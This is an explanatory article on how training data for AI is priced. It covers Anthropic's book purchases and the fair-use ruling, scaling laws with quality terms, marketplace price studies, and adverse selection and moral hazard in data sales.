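# How markets price training data for AI: quantity, quality and provenance

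## What is bought and sold when data is traded for training

Training data is the collection of examples that developers use to fit a machine-learning model. The examples might be books, web pages, conversations and computer code for a model that writes text, or photographs of skin, each labelled with a pathologist's finding, for a model that detects skin cancer. Developers took much of their early text from the open web, but Fortune (2026) reported that they increasingly look beyond it for good writing. They buy books, license archives and hire people to produce new material. Buyers and sellers have no agreed way to price training data.

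Data is an input to AI production, alongside computing power and labour. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, write an AI company's output as Y = f(K, L, D, A), where K is capital (including computers), L is labour, D is data and A is the state of the technology. They do not commit to a form for f. Estimating it would ideally require each company's records of its datasets, model performance and revenue, but no such records are public.

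Published figures suggest that AI labs spend far more on computing than on data, although none of the data figures covers one lab's whole bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the same six months, Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million from all its customers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

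### One purchase, from bookseller to model

Court records from a copyright suit document one purchase in detail. In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". His team wrote to distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk. The sellers included the used-book dealers Better World Books and World of Books, and the books often came in batches of tens of thousands. According to the Washington Post report excerpted by Price (2026) in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting up millions of books within about a year.

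The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic then turned the books into training data. Contractors stripped off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with machine-readable text, and Anthropic catalogued the collection. Engineers browsed the catalogue by language, subject and whether the author was famous, then copied the books they thought best for a given model. The selections for two different models each used only a fraction of the scanned books. The engineers removed headers, footers and page numbers from the chosen texts, and could remove duplicate books. Software then cut the text into short runs of characters, called tokens, and replaced each with a number. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and are on average somewhat shorter than an English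 word. During training, the model processed the tokens repeatedly until it had learned the statistical relationships among them.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites for free, and later bought some of the same titles. For those titles, it was paying for a lawfully acquired copy of text it already had. By then it had become "not so gung ho about" pirated books "for legal reasons".

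The court also considered what Anthropic could have done without books. It could have paid staff writers for examples of good prose, had engineers improve bad examples, or bought more rounds of training. Data, labour and computing power can therefore substitute for one another to some extent, and the cost of the alternatives limits what a buyer will pay for data.

### Quantity, quality and provenance

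Quantity is the number of tokens, images, minutes or records, and is the easiest of the three to state. Quality here means how much a given amount of data improves the buyer's model on the buyer's task. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who made it, what consent and licence apply to it, and how it was later changed.

Ten novels of about 75,000 words each contain roughly a million tokens. A dataset of machine-written product listings, copied from websites that nobody recorded, could be the same size. A company that wants its model to write well will get more from the novels, and Anthropic did come to value books most for "good writing" of the kind an editor would approve. A company building a shopping assistant might prefer the listings. Quality in this sense depends on how well a dataset suits a particular buyer, so a seller cannot simply list it as a fixed property of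 the data.

The two datasets also differ in provenance, but isolating that difference requires comparing copies of the same text. Anthropic's library happened to allow this comparison because it held five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* and at least one scan of a purchased copy. A model would learn much the same from either, but their legal treatment differed. The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission, and the judge found that it covered scanning purchased books for the library but not keeping pirated copies there.

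### Why data does not trade like grain or oil

Data is a nonrival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at once. In their simplest model, a firm's output is Y = D^η × L, where D is data, L is labour and η measures how much data matters. Doubling the workers doubles output with no new data, because the whole firm draws on the same dataset. Doubling both labour and data more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Output rises by a factor of 2^(1+η), or about 2.14 if η is 0.1.

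In a competitive grain market, the price tends towards the cost of growing one more bushel. Datasets can't be priced this way because another copy costs almost nothing, and selling at that price would not cover the cost of creating the dataset.

Buyers care who else has the data, even though its use is nonrival. Jones and Tonetti show that firms may hoard data for fear that sharing it would help a competitor displace them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that exclusive access earns a premium and that some data loses value as more people get it. Test questions, for example, no longer measure what a model can do once they leak into training sets.

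The same dataset is also worth different amounts to different buyers because they already own different data. A lab that has scanned the ten novels gains almost nothing from a second set. Oil buyers' needs differ too, but a refinery can still use another barrel of the grade it bought last week.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think data could acquire standards like those developed for grain. Grain traders often disputed quality until grading, warehouse receipts and futures contracts made one lot interchangeable with another. The precedent seems weaker than they suggest. A grade helps when buyers broadly agree on what is better, and buyers of training data often do not. Data is also harder to inspect before a sale, because inspecting it can give the inspector a copy.

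### The inspection problem

A buyer cannot judge data without seeing it, but can copy it after seeing it. This argument goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treated information as a commodity to examine whether competitive markets would pay for enough research.

Arrow argued that the owner of a piece of information cannot simply sell it on an open market, because the first purchaser can reproduce it at little or no cost and end the owner's monopoly. He also described a "fundamental paradox" for the buyer, who cannot know what the information is worth without seeing it but, after seeing it, "has in effect acquired it without cost". The paradox would disappear, he noted, if the seller could keep full rights over the use of the information. When sellers cannot, buyers rely on cruder guides, such as the average value of that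 class of information in the past. An average price gives sellers of better data a reason to leave the market, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider this problem especially acute for training data, because a buyer who inspects the data gets a perfect replica and not just some knowledge of it. That is true if the buyer sees everything, but a sample of a hundred records from a million reveals only a ten-thousandth of the data. Much then depends on how fairly the sample represents the rest. Jones and Tonetti also point out that an owner can encrypt a large dataset and monitor access to it, whereas engineers who change jobs take ideas with them.

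Arrow's solution, enforceable rights, is available to some sellers but mostly unavailable to others. Copyright covers a novel, but Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas explain in *Markets for data* that it usually covers only the arrangement of a database of measurements. A user who reorders the entries may escape it. An outsider without access to the user's systems may also be unable to prove that a particular source was used to produce a particular result. Owners of such data rely on secrecy and contracts.

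Koutroumpis and colleagues class data as an experience good, whose value shows only in use, or even as a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, as with their example of a dietary supplement. They conclude that provenance serves as a practical substitute for quality, since even the seller may not know how good the data is. This is more convincing for sensor readings, where the method of collection is strong evidence of accuracy, than for novels, since a receipt is no evidence of how well a novel is written.

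Large AI companies can also learn more about data than the label "credence good" implies. Anthropic trained on different subsets of its books and compared the results. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes model developers who now run ablations, training with and without a purchased dataset, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. However, these tests come after payment, and a small buyer may not be able to afford them.

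### Units of sale

Researchers count tokens, economists discuss datasets and privacy regulators deal with individual records. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas arrange the possible units in a hierarchy of five.

| Unit | What it is | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The smallest fragment a model processes | Charges for running a model |
| Record | One observation or labelled example | Labelling platforms, bulk orders |
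| Dataset | A curated collection of records | Licences |
| Corpus | Several datasets combined | Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training |
| Stream | A continuous feed in order of time | Paid access to news, posts or sensor readings |

Unlike the other units, the token is mainly a measure of size for training data. None of the listed training-data deals is priced per token, and the market cited for token pricing is the one where customers pay to use a finished model.

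Training data can be sold by the record, but a record is evidently not a standard unit, since prices vary enormously. Stock images have sold for a few cents each, while 虎嗅网 reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of what a user did in an application. At that rate, 10,000 records cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

### Forms of contract

Most trades are private deals between two parties. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares data with land, labour, capital and entrepreneurship, and classes only data as hard to turn into cash. Open marketplaces have struggled. Microsoft, for example, closed its Azure DataMarket in 2017 after seven poor years.

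The simplest arrangement is payment per unit, normally a unit the trade already uses, such as a book title, a music track or a minute of video. It comes closest to a posted price, a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price that is the same for every buyer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find it where the units are clearly separate and fairly even in value, and where a publisher or platform can bargain for many creators at once. Anthropic also paid per unit when it bought books, but it bought paper copies and took no licence from the publishers.

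Large deals are more often time-limited licences. The buyer pays a fee for access to an archive or a feed, and the seller keeps ownership and can usually license the same material to others. The seller is typically an aggregator, a firm that collects other people's data or works and sells access to them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals and find that only 7 pay the original creators. The count is rough because their list mixes licences with company takeovers and a court settlement, and it marks payment to creators as unclear or partial in several of the other 17. Aggregators also get some data without paying for it, when users of a free service grant rights to their posts under the terms of use.

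Payment for labelling covers work on existing data. Scale AI, for instance, organises people who annotate and check raw material, and charges the buyer for the labour and the quality control. Commissioned data is created only when a buyer orders it. Mercor's customers pay for experts' time plus a margin, and about two thirds of its revenue goes to the contractors. Advertised rates reach $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

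Paying for work avoids some of the difficulty of valuing a finished dataset, but it creates moral hazard, the seller's temptation to save effort that the buyer cannot observe. Arrow discussed a contract similar to the hourly one. When the cost of a weapon was very uncertain, the military paid the supplier's costs plus a fee, which relieved the supplier of the risk but also weakened the incentive to be efficient.

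Free public data competes with all of these. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, cost nothing to obtain. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call such collections a "competitive floor" for commercial markets, but the effect they describe is a ceiling, because free substitutes keep private prices down. Suppose a private dataset would add $1 million to a buyer's income, and a free one would add $800,000 after $50,000 of cleaning. The free option is worth $750,000 net, so the buyer should pay at most $250,000 for the private one. The ceiling limits the price only where the free data is a real substitute. Free data has little effect on the price of hospital records or a lawyer's reasoning if nothing similar is public. The ceiling also rises as more websites restrict crawling.

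People disagree about whether the price of training data should depend on its quantity, its measured contribution, its documented origin or its cost of production. The argument for quantity is that more data is linked to lower error by scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. If price depended on contribution, buyers would pay each seller according to data valuation, the family of methods that estimate how much a record or dataset adds to a model's performance. If it depended on origin, they would pay more for data with a reliable record of its source, consent and licence. Under pricing by cost of production, they would pay for the work of making the data.

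## The case for pricing data by quantity

Quantity is a practical basis for price because both parties can check it. If a contract sets a price per million tokens, the buyer and the seller can run the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) over the delivered files and get the same count, and a judge could repeat the count. A contract that tied payment to quality would have to specify a model, a training procedure and a test, and the seller would have to trust the buyer to run them honestly. For a small purchase, the training and testing could cost more than the data.

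Records vary widely in value, but many of the differences average out in a large order. A buyer who knows the pool's average value can therefore pay by the record and get roughly what it paid for, without anyone grading individual records. Suppose the records in a pool are worth $1 each to a buyer on average, with a standard deviation of $5, because most are nearly worthless and a few are very useful. The average value of 100 records drawn at random would typically differ from $1 by about 50 cents. With a million records, the typical difference is half a cent.

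This only works if the seller draws the records at random and doesn't hold back the best ones. Buying more records also doesn't help with a fault in the whole pool, such as a labelling tool that marks every wolf as a dog. The contract also needs a sensible unit. Some trades already sell by the book, the image or the minute, but a seller paid by the token could deliver the same page twice, so the parties would have to agree to count only distinct text.

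### What another token adds

The main technical argument for paying by quantity comes from scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues established the pattern for large language models in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues refined it in 2022 into the "Chinchilla" law, which researchers still use as a starting point. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain its terms:

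L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from many training runs.

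*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) quotes B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 for the data term, from the 2022 work. Each doubling of the data multiplies this term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which reduces it by about 18%. Because the term is smaller each time, each doubling reduces it by a smaller absolute amount.

| Tokens before doubling | Data term before | Data term after | Fall in loss |
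|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.115 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.077 | 0.017 |

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A fall of 0.115 raises the geometric mean of this probability by about 12%, and a fall of 0.017 raises it by about 1.7%. The larger developer needs 1,000 times as many new tokens for about a seventh of the improvement, so each new token reduces its loss by roughly 1/7,000 as much. The second row extrapolates beyond the 2022 fit, which used training runs of up to about 400 billion tokens.

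A flat price per token can't reflect these differences. By the same formula, ten novels containing a million tokens would lower the smaller developer's loss by about 0.00002 and the larger one's by about 0.000000003. The larger developer would not necessarily pay 7,000 times less, because a company with hundreds of millions of users might earn far more from a tiny improvement than a start-up would from a big one. Scaling laws measure how data affects loss, and converting that effect into money requires knowing the buyer's business.

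A buyer can also reuse the data it has. The 2022 law assumes that a model trains on each token only once. Muennighoff and colleagues added repetition in 2023. In their formula, the first repeat is worth almost as much as fresh data, and the value of each further repeat falls towards zero. For a buyer that has trained on its archive only once, a second pass is therefore a nearly free substitute for buying a second archive.

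Repeating old text becomes a poorer substitute for new text the more it is done. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text, and found that repetition eventually raises the loss. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty, P × R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N is the number of model parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks as distinct text increases. New text should therefore be worth most to a developer with a large model, plenty of computing power and a small archive. A company working in a specialised field or a less common language may well fit that description.

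### Adding quality to the formula

The 2022 formula gives a token of spam the same weight as a token from a good textbook. If poor quality had the same effect as having fewer tokens, buyers and sellers could keep a price per token and agree on a discount for poor data.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested something close to this. They replaced the data term with B/(D^β × Q^γ), where Q is the share of undamaged samples and γ measures how much damage matters. They trained language models on datasets of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and damaged up to half the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They also trained translation models, blanking out half the tokens in each damaged sample.

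The fitted exponent on data quality, γ, was about 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. The paper concludes that a dataset's effective size falls more slowly than its quality, which is right for translation but not, on the paper's own numbers, for language modelling. Dataset size, D, also has an exponent, β, so the effective size is D × Q^(γ/β), where Q is quality. In the language experiment β was about 0.40, so γ/β is almost exactly 1, and a dataset with half its samples damaged is worth about half as many clean tokens. In translation, it is worth about 62% as many.

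That still supports pricing by quantity. A language-model developer that knew 20% of the records were damaged in this way could ask for about 20% off. However, random noise is an easy fault to price, and real datasets also contain text that is dull, repetitive, or wrong but plausible.

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied real differences in quality. The team, mostly at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, scored English web text with automatic classifiers and sorted it into six bands. In their fitted formula, a token in each band carries about 40% as much information as one in the band above (a factor of e^−0.922). One token from the top 5% is then worth about 2.5 tokens from the next 15%, and about 40 from the band 60% to 80% of the way down the ranking. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution, because the team assumed the same proportional drop between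 all neighbouring bands and fitted only its size. Still, the formula predicted the loss of larger models and unfamiliar data mixtures with an average error of 0.15%.

On those ratios alone, a price that ignored quality would be badly wrong. But the best text runs out. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a source of 500 billion tokens, the formula gives these as the best mixtures:

| Training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
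|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 54.8% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 trillion | 39.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

The top band holds only 25 billion distinct tokens, and the longer run repeats each of them about 16 times. After that many repeats, new text of middling quality is worth more than another pass over the best text. A developer planning the longer run would take a fifth of the training data from the third band, while one planning the shorter run would have almost no use for it.

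Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, provide the best recent evidence for pricing data by quantity. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the Common Crawl web archive and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and compared the lowest loss reached on each dataset, regardless of how much computing it took. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions.

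They also added documents whose words they had shuffled. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these documents than without them, except in the run with eight times as much shuffled text as original text. "France" still appears near "Paris" in a scrambled sentence, and a large enough model can apparently learn from this without picking up the bad grammar.

This argument for quantity applies only at enormous scale. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on data from a standard filter at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. With less computing power, filtering still gives better results. They also expect false statements to do real harm, since a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They checked a few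 subjects and found that pages supporting a correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one, which suggests the web contains fairly little of this kind of falsehood.

The drawbacks of buying only the best text can appear much sooner. *Introspective X Training* (2026) attaches a quality label to each piece of training text. In its experiments, models trained only on the top tier did worse beyond about 10^21 operations. The suggested cause is overfitting once the small top tier runs out. Keeping and labelling all the text worked better than throwing the weaker text away.

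These findings do little to help sellers of ordinary web pages, which Common Crawl provides for free. They most help sellers whose text is new to the buyer and has no free equivalent, even if that text is unremarkable.

### What sellers ask for in data marketplaces

Sellers' listings are one way to check whether they charge by quantity. Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2023), in *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, collected listings for 215,075 data products from ten online marketplaces and 30 individual providers. Most were free. Of the 11,823 paid products, 4,162 had a clear price, and sellers left the price of most others to negotiation.

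Subscriptions had a median price of $1,417 a month and a maximum of $150,000, while single purchases had a median of $2,176 and a maximum of $500,000. These are list prices, and the study has no data on what buyers paid or whether a product ever sold. Products with a public price may also be the ones that suit a standard price. The listings cover business data of all kinds, including contact lists and stock-market filings, much of which nobody would use to train a language model.

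To find out which features of a listing were associated with price, the researchers trained regression models to predict the logarithm of each product's price. They grouped the features into sets, such as the words of the description, the file format, how often the seller updated the data, and the volume, meaning the number of people, companies or other units covered. Their best model accounted for 84% of the variation across all products.

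They then measured each group's importance by its Shapley value. This is the average improvement in the model's fit from adding the group to each possible combination of the other groups. The ranges below cover the three types of regression model that worked well enough to use.

| Type of data | Volume | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.24–0.29 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Financial | 0.18–0.22 | 0.16–0.27 |
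| Healthcare | 0.13–0.17 | 0.23–0.29 |

Volume was the most important group for marketing data in all three models. Removing it lowered the share of variation the models explained by 14 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for healthcare data. Azcoitia and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the healthcare listings, which ranged from contact lists of doctors to results from clinical trials. A thousand addresses have little in common with the same number of trial records. Marketing products are more alike, and many are lists of people or firms to contact, so buyers learn more from a count.

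This fits the theoretical case quite well, since counting works best where units resemble each other. But the evidence has a large gap, because the researchers had no independent measure of quality and could only see whether sellers' descriptions used words such as "quality" and "accurate". A strong link between volume and price could mean that buyers care mainly about volume, or that volume is the only thing they can check. The link also does not establish a constant price per unit, since no single feature had a linear relationship with price across the whole sample.

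### When one price for every buyer earns the most

Sellers who list a price usually charge every buyer the same. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024; revised November 2026) gives conditions under which a seller earns the most by posting a single price for the full dataset, even though buyers differ in what they need and the seller could in principle make a different dataset for each.

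The leading example is a market for labelled data that improves safety classifiers, which are programs that check an AI system's responses and block harmful ones. Provider A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Provider B's flags 16 and lets through 44. If safe and harmful responses are equally common, both classifiers are right 70% of the time. Providers like A make up 2.5% of buyers, and providers like B make up 37.5%. The remaining 60% are a third type, C, which values the full dataset more highly.

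Prices in the example are in units of accuracy, so a buyer would pay up to 0.30 for data that raised its accuracy from 70% to 100%. If providers always use their own classifiers in the same way, the seller does best by tailoring:

| Dataset | Share of false alarms removed | Share of missed harms removed | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| Tailored to B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
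| Full | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

The average revenue per buyer is 0.025 × 0.10 + 0.375 × 0.26 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.31.

The scheme fails if a provider can retune its classifier. Suppose A buys B's dataset and sets its own classifier to allow everything. Without the dataset, the classifier would be right only half the time, but all its errors would be missed harms, which B's dataset corrects. A gets perfect accuracy for a price of 0.26. Its accuracy minus the price is 0.74, compared with 0.70 from the dataset meant for it. Once the seller accounts for this, its best option is to offer the full dataset to everyone at 0.30. Retuning therefore eliminates the gain from tailoring, which was only 0.01 per buyer.

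The general theorem for two-way classification needs a condition on how buyers' errors vary. Let e be a buyer's pair of error rates, counting false alarms and misses as shares of all cases, and let f(e) be the density of buyers with that pair. The condition is

3f(e) + e · ∇f(e) ≥ 0

where ∇f is the gradient of the density. Put simply, buyers with large errors must not be too rare compared with buyers who have small ones. If both error rates double, the density may fall by a factor of eight at most. An even spread of buyers over all the possible pairs passes easily. In that case the best price works out at about 0.29, and two-thirds of buyers purchase.

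The proof uses the fact that a buyer can always make its own model less informative, for instance by ignoring it some of the time. A buyer with better data can therefore imitate one with worse data, so the seller has to leave the buyer with better data at least as high a total payoff. Buyers whose models are useless can all imitate each other, whichever errors they make, so the seller has to give them all the same gain. These limits leave the seller little room to charge according to the type of error. When the density condition holds, the seller can earn as much as the limits allow by setting a single price for the full dataset. Huang and colleagues extend the result to classification with more than two categories, provided that buyers' datasets differ only in certain kinds of label noise.

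The theorem is a strong argument for a uniform price in the setting it describes, but it supports pricing by quantity less than it may seem to. The seller charges one fee for all the data rather than a price per token, and would not gain by offering half the dataset for half the money. The theorem also assumes that the buyer knows exactly what each dataset on offer would do for it, while the seller does not know how good the buyer's own data is. The result therefore does not show that a uniform price would work in a market where sellers conceal poor quality.

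### How the number of copies affects the price

Huang and colleagues also assume that a buyer does not care who else has the data. Competitors usually do care. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, model firms that use data to reduce their production costs. Two firms compete on price to supply each product, and a firm makes a profit only when it has the data and its rival does not. The value of a copy to each holder, per period, is

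x(a − bn)

where x measures the quality of the data, n is the number of holders, and a and b are constants. With almost no other holders a copy is worth xa, and each additional holder reduces that by xb. In their model, the value reaches zero when every firm has a copy.

Suppose ten firms compete, and a copy of a dataset is worth $100,000 × (1 − k/10) a year to each firm that holds it when k firms do. With one holder, the seller can charge $90,000. With five, it can charge each $50,000 and collect $250,000. With nine, it can charge each only $10,000, for a total of $90,000. The dataset has the same number of tokens in each case. The seller would therefore prefer to stop at five, and those five buyers would also prefer that it sell no more copies.

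A seller that has sold a dataset to five firms still has a reason to sell it to a sixth, because the sale brings in more money and the loss falls on the earlier buyers. A contract could forbid further sales, but the seller could rename the dataset, recombine its columns or add a little noise, and the buyers would struggle to prove that the new product was the old one. Each buyer might also wait for another to pay for a lawsuit.

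Buyers who foresee this pay less from the start. In the model's exact solution, if both sides value a dollar in the next period at 90 cents now, buyers pay about 32% of what they would pay if they knew sales would end with them. The seller's total revenue from a dataset of given quality is about 48% of what it could earn with a binding promise. Since the seller also collects less for each improvement in quality, it invests less in quality.

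In the model, a subscription largely solves the problem. Buyers pay again each period and can see how many subscribers there are, so a seller that takes on too many soon has to lower its fee. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp examined more than 3,000 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace, and found that over 80% offered a subscription and 64% a one-time purchase. Many offered both. Older and better-funded sellers were more likely to use subscriptions. This matches the model's prediction that a seller short of cash will prefer money up front, although the correlation could have other explanations.

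The remedy suits a live feed better than a fixed archive. Once a lab has finished training on an archive, it may have no reason to renew, and cancelling its access does not remove what the model has learned. For an archive, a licence that caps the number of licensees addresses dilution more directly, but only if buyers can detect and prove a breach. Dilution also matters less when buyers do not compete. A hospital training a model on scans loses little if a hospital in another country buys the same scans, so the seller could reasonably charge both the full price.

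## The case that quantity pricing fails when quality is hidden

A buyer that knows the average value of the records on offer can safely pay by the record, since differences between records cancel out in a large order. But that average may depend on the price, because sellers decide whether to offer their data at the going rate, and those with the best records have the most reason to refuse. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the standard account of the consequences.

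### Akerlof's argument

Akerlof, an economist, took used cars as his example. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"). A buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car on sale, which is worth less than a good one, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. The average quality then falls, and buyers offer less. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but noted that people can presumably tell good money from bad.

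With many grades of car, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality x ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on sale therefore has quality p/2 and is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. A price above 2 brings out no better cars, so no cars sell at any price.

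Trade would survive here only if buyers valued cars at twice what owners do. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) examines similar thresholds for other spreads of quality and notes that two markets with the same average quality can deteriorate in different ways.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which sellers cheat their customers and the honest trade it prevents.

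### The same argument with records

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models hidden data quality as the variance (the average squared error) of a seller's records. Each seller's records are measurements of the same unknown quantity. Their error variance is either low or high, and only the seller knows which. Averaging n independent records with error variance σ² gives an estimate with variance σ²/n, so four records with variance 4σ² are as informative as one with variance σ².

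Suppose that a record's value to the buyer is proportional to its information, and that the figures are as follows:

| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | σ² | 4σ² |
| Value to the buyer | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Cost to make | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| Gain from trade | $0.40 | $0.20 |

Both kinds of record would sell if the buyer could tell them apart. If it can't, and half the records on offer are good, it will pay no more than the average value of a record, which is 0.5 × $1.60 + 0.5 × $0.40 = $1.00. Good records cost $1.20 to make, so their sellers leave. The buyer works out that only poor records remain and pays at most $0.40, which still gives their sellers a profit. For every 100 records originally on offer, sales of poor records still produce $10 of gains from trade, but the $20 that good records would have produced is lost.

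Good data survives only if the average value covers its cost. If g is the share of good records on offer, this means

1.60g + 0.40(1 − g) ≥ 1.20

which gives g ≥ 2/3. At exactly two thirds, the sellers of good records only break even. The threshold depends heavily on their costs. If a good record cost $0.90, a share of about 42% would be enough, and the half-and-half market would survive. At $1.50, the share would have to be about 92%. Hidden quality therefore doesn't always ruin a market.

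The $1.00 figure applies when each lot comes from one seller and is therefore all good or all poor. An aggregator might instead shuffle good and poor records together. If the buyer takes an unweighted average of a half-and-half mixture, the variance of its estimate is 2.5σ²/n, and each record carries 40% as much information as a good one. The buyer would then pay $0.64 rather than $1.00, and good data would stay on the market only if it made up at least eight ninths of the mixture.

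If value is proportional to information, four poor records that cost $0.80 to make are worth as much as one good record that costs $1.20, because they contain the same amount of information. A buyer who could get unlimited poor records would then lose nothing if the good ones disappeared. But the buyer does lose when records are scarce, as with scans of patients who have a rare disease, or when errors don't cancel. If 100 labellers misread an instruction in the same way, for example, hiring 300 more won't fix it. The assumption of proportional value is also doubtful for very large orders, because scaling laws imply that each extra token helps less than the one before.

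Unlike a car, the same data can be sold to several buyers, and the seller pays the $1.20 only once. With two buyers, each needs to pay only $0.60, so good data stays on the market if it makes up at least a sixth of the records on offer. With three buyers, even the lowest price, $0.40, covers the cost. Akerlof's argument is therefore strongest for data that a seller makes for one buyer or sells exclusively.

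The case is weaker for archives, because their owners have already paid to make them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that HarperCollins licenses books at a flat $5,000 a title and splits the money equally with authors. An author whose book is unusually useful might hold out for more, or worry that a model will imitate it, but the money already spent on writing it is no reason to refuse a $2,500 share. The flat price could still discourage people from writing new books.

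This argument assumes that the seller knows more about the data than the buyer does, which isn't always true. When the seller does know more, price should be a poor guide to accuracy, and researchers can test this prediction in markets for advertising audiences.

### When the seller chooses the quality

Akerlof's car owners choose only whether to sell a car of fixed quality, while people who make data also choose how carefully to make it. In the example, careless work saves $1.00 a record, and a buyer who can't see the difference pays the same price. If 90% of records are good, that price can be as high as $1.48. At $1.48, a careful seller makes $0.28 a record and a careless one makes $1.28. Meeting the two-thirds threshold keeps good data on the market only if quality is already fixed. Otherwise, careful sellers who stay have a reason to become careless, which is moral hazard rather than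 adverse selection.

A seller paid per record can cheaply raise the count by delivering the same document twice, padding files with boilerplate, generating text with a language model, or labelling images after barely looking at them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no bonus at all. In their model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and who does some of both kinds of task, the best rate of pay for a measured task is

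α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the employer's gain from each extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the gain from each extra unit on the unmeasured one. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a data buyer gains 10 cents from an extra unit of effort on labelling speed and 8 cents from one on care, and the worker drops half a unit of care for each extra unit of speed. The buyer should pay 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 cents per unit of effort on speed. If the worker dropped 1.25 units of care instead, the best rate would be zero.

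Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. If the worker finds effort on either part equally tiring, even a tiny piece rate leads them to put all their effort into the measured part. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favour either part and will follow instructions, so the fixed wage is the best contract. This supports paying expert labellers by the hour. However, the proof also assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems a safer assumption for a lawyer on a long contract than for an anonymous online worker.

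Piece rates can still work if someone checks the quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality closely. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the harder-to-measure tasks to another. A data company could pay transcribers by the page and reviewers by the hour.

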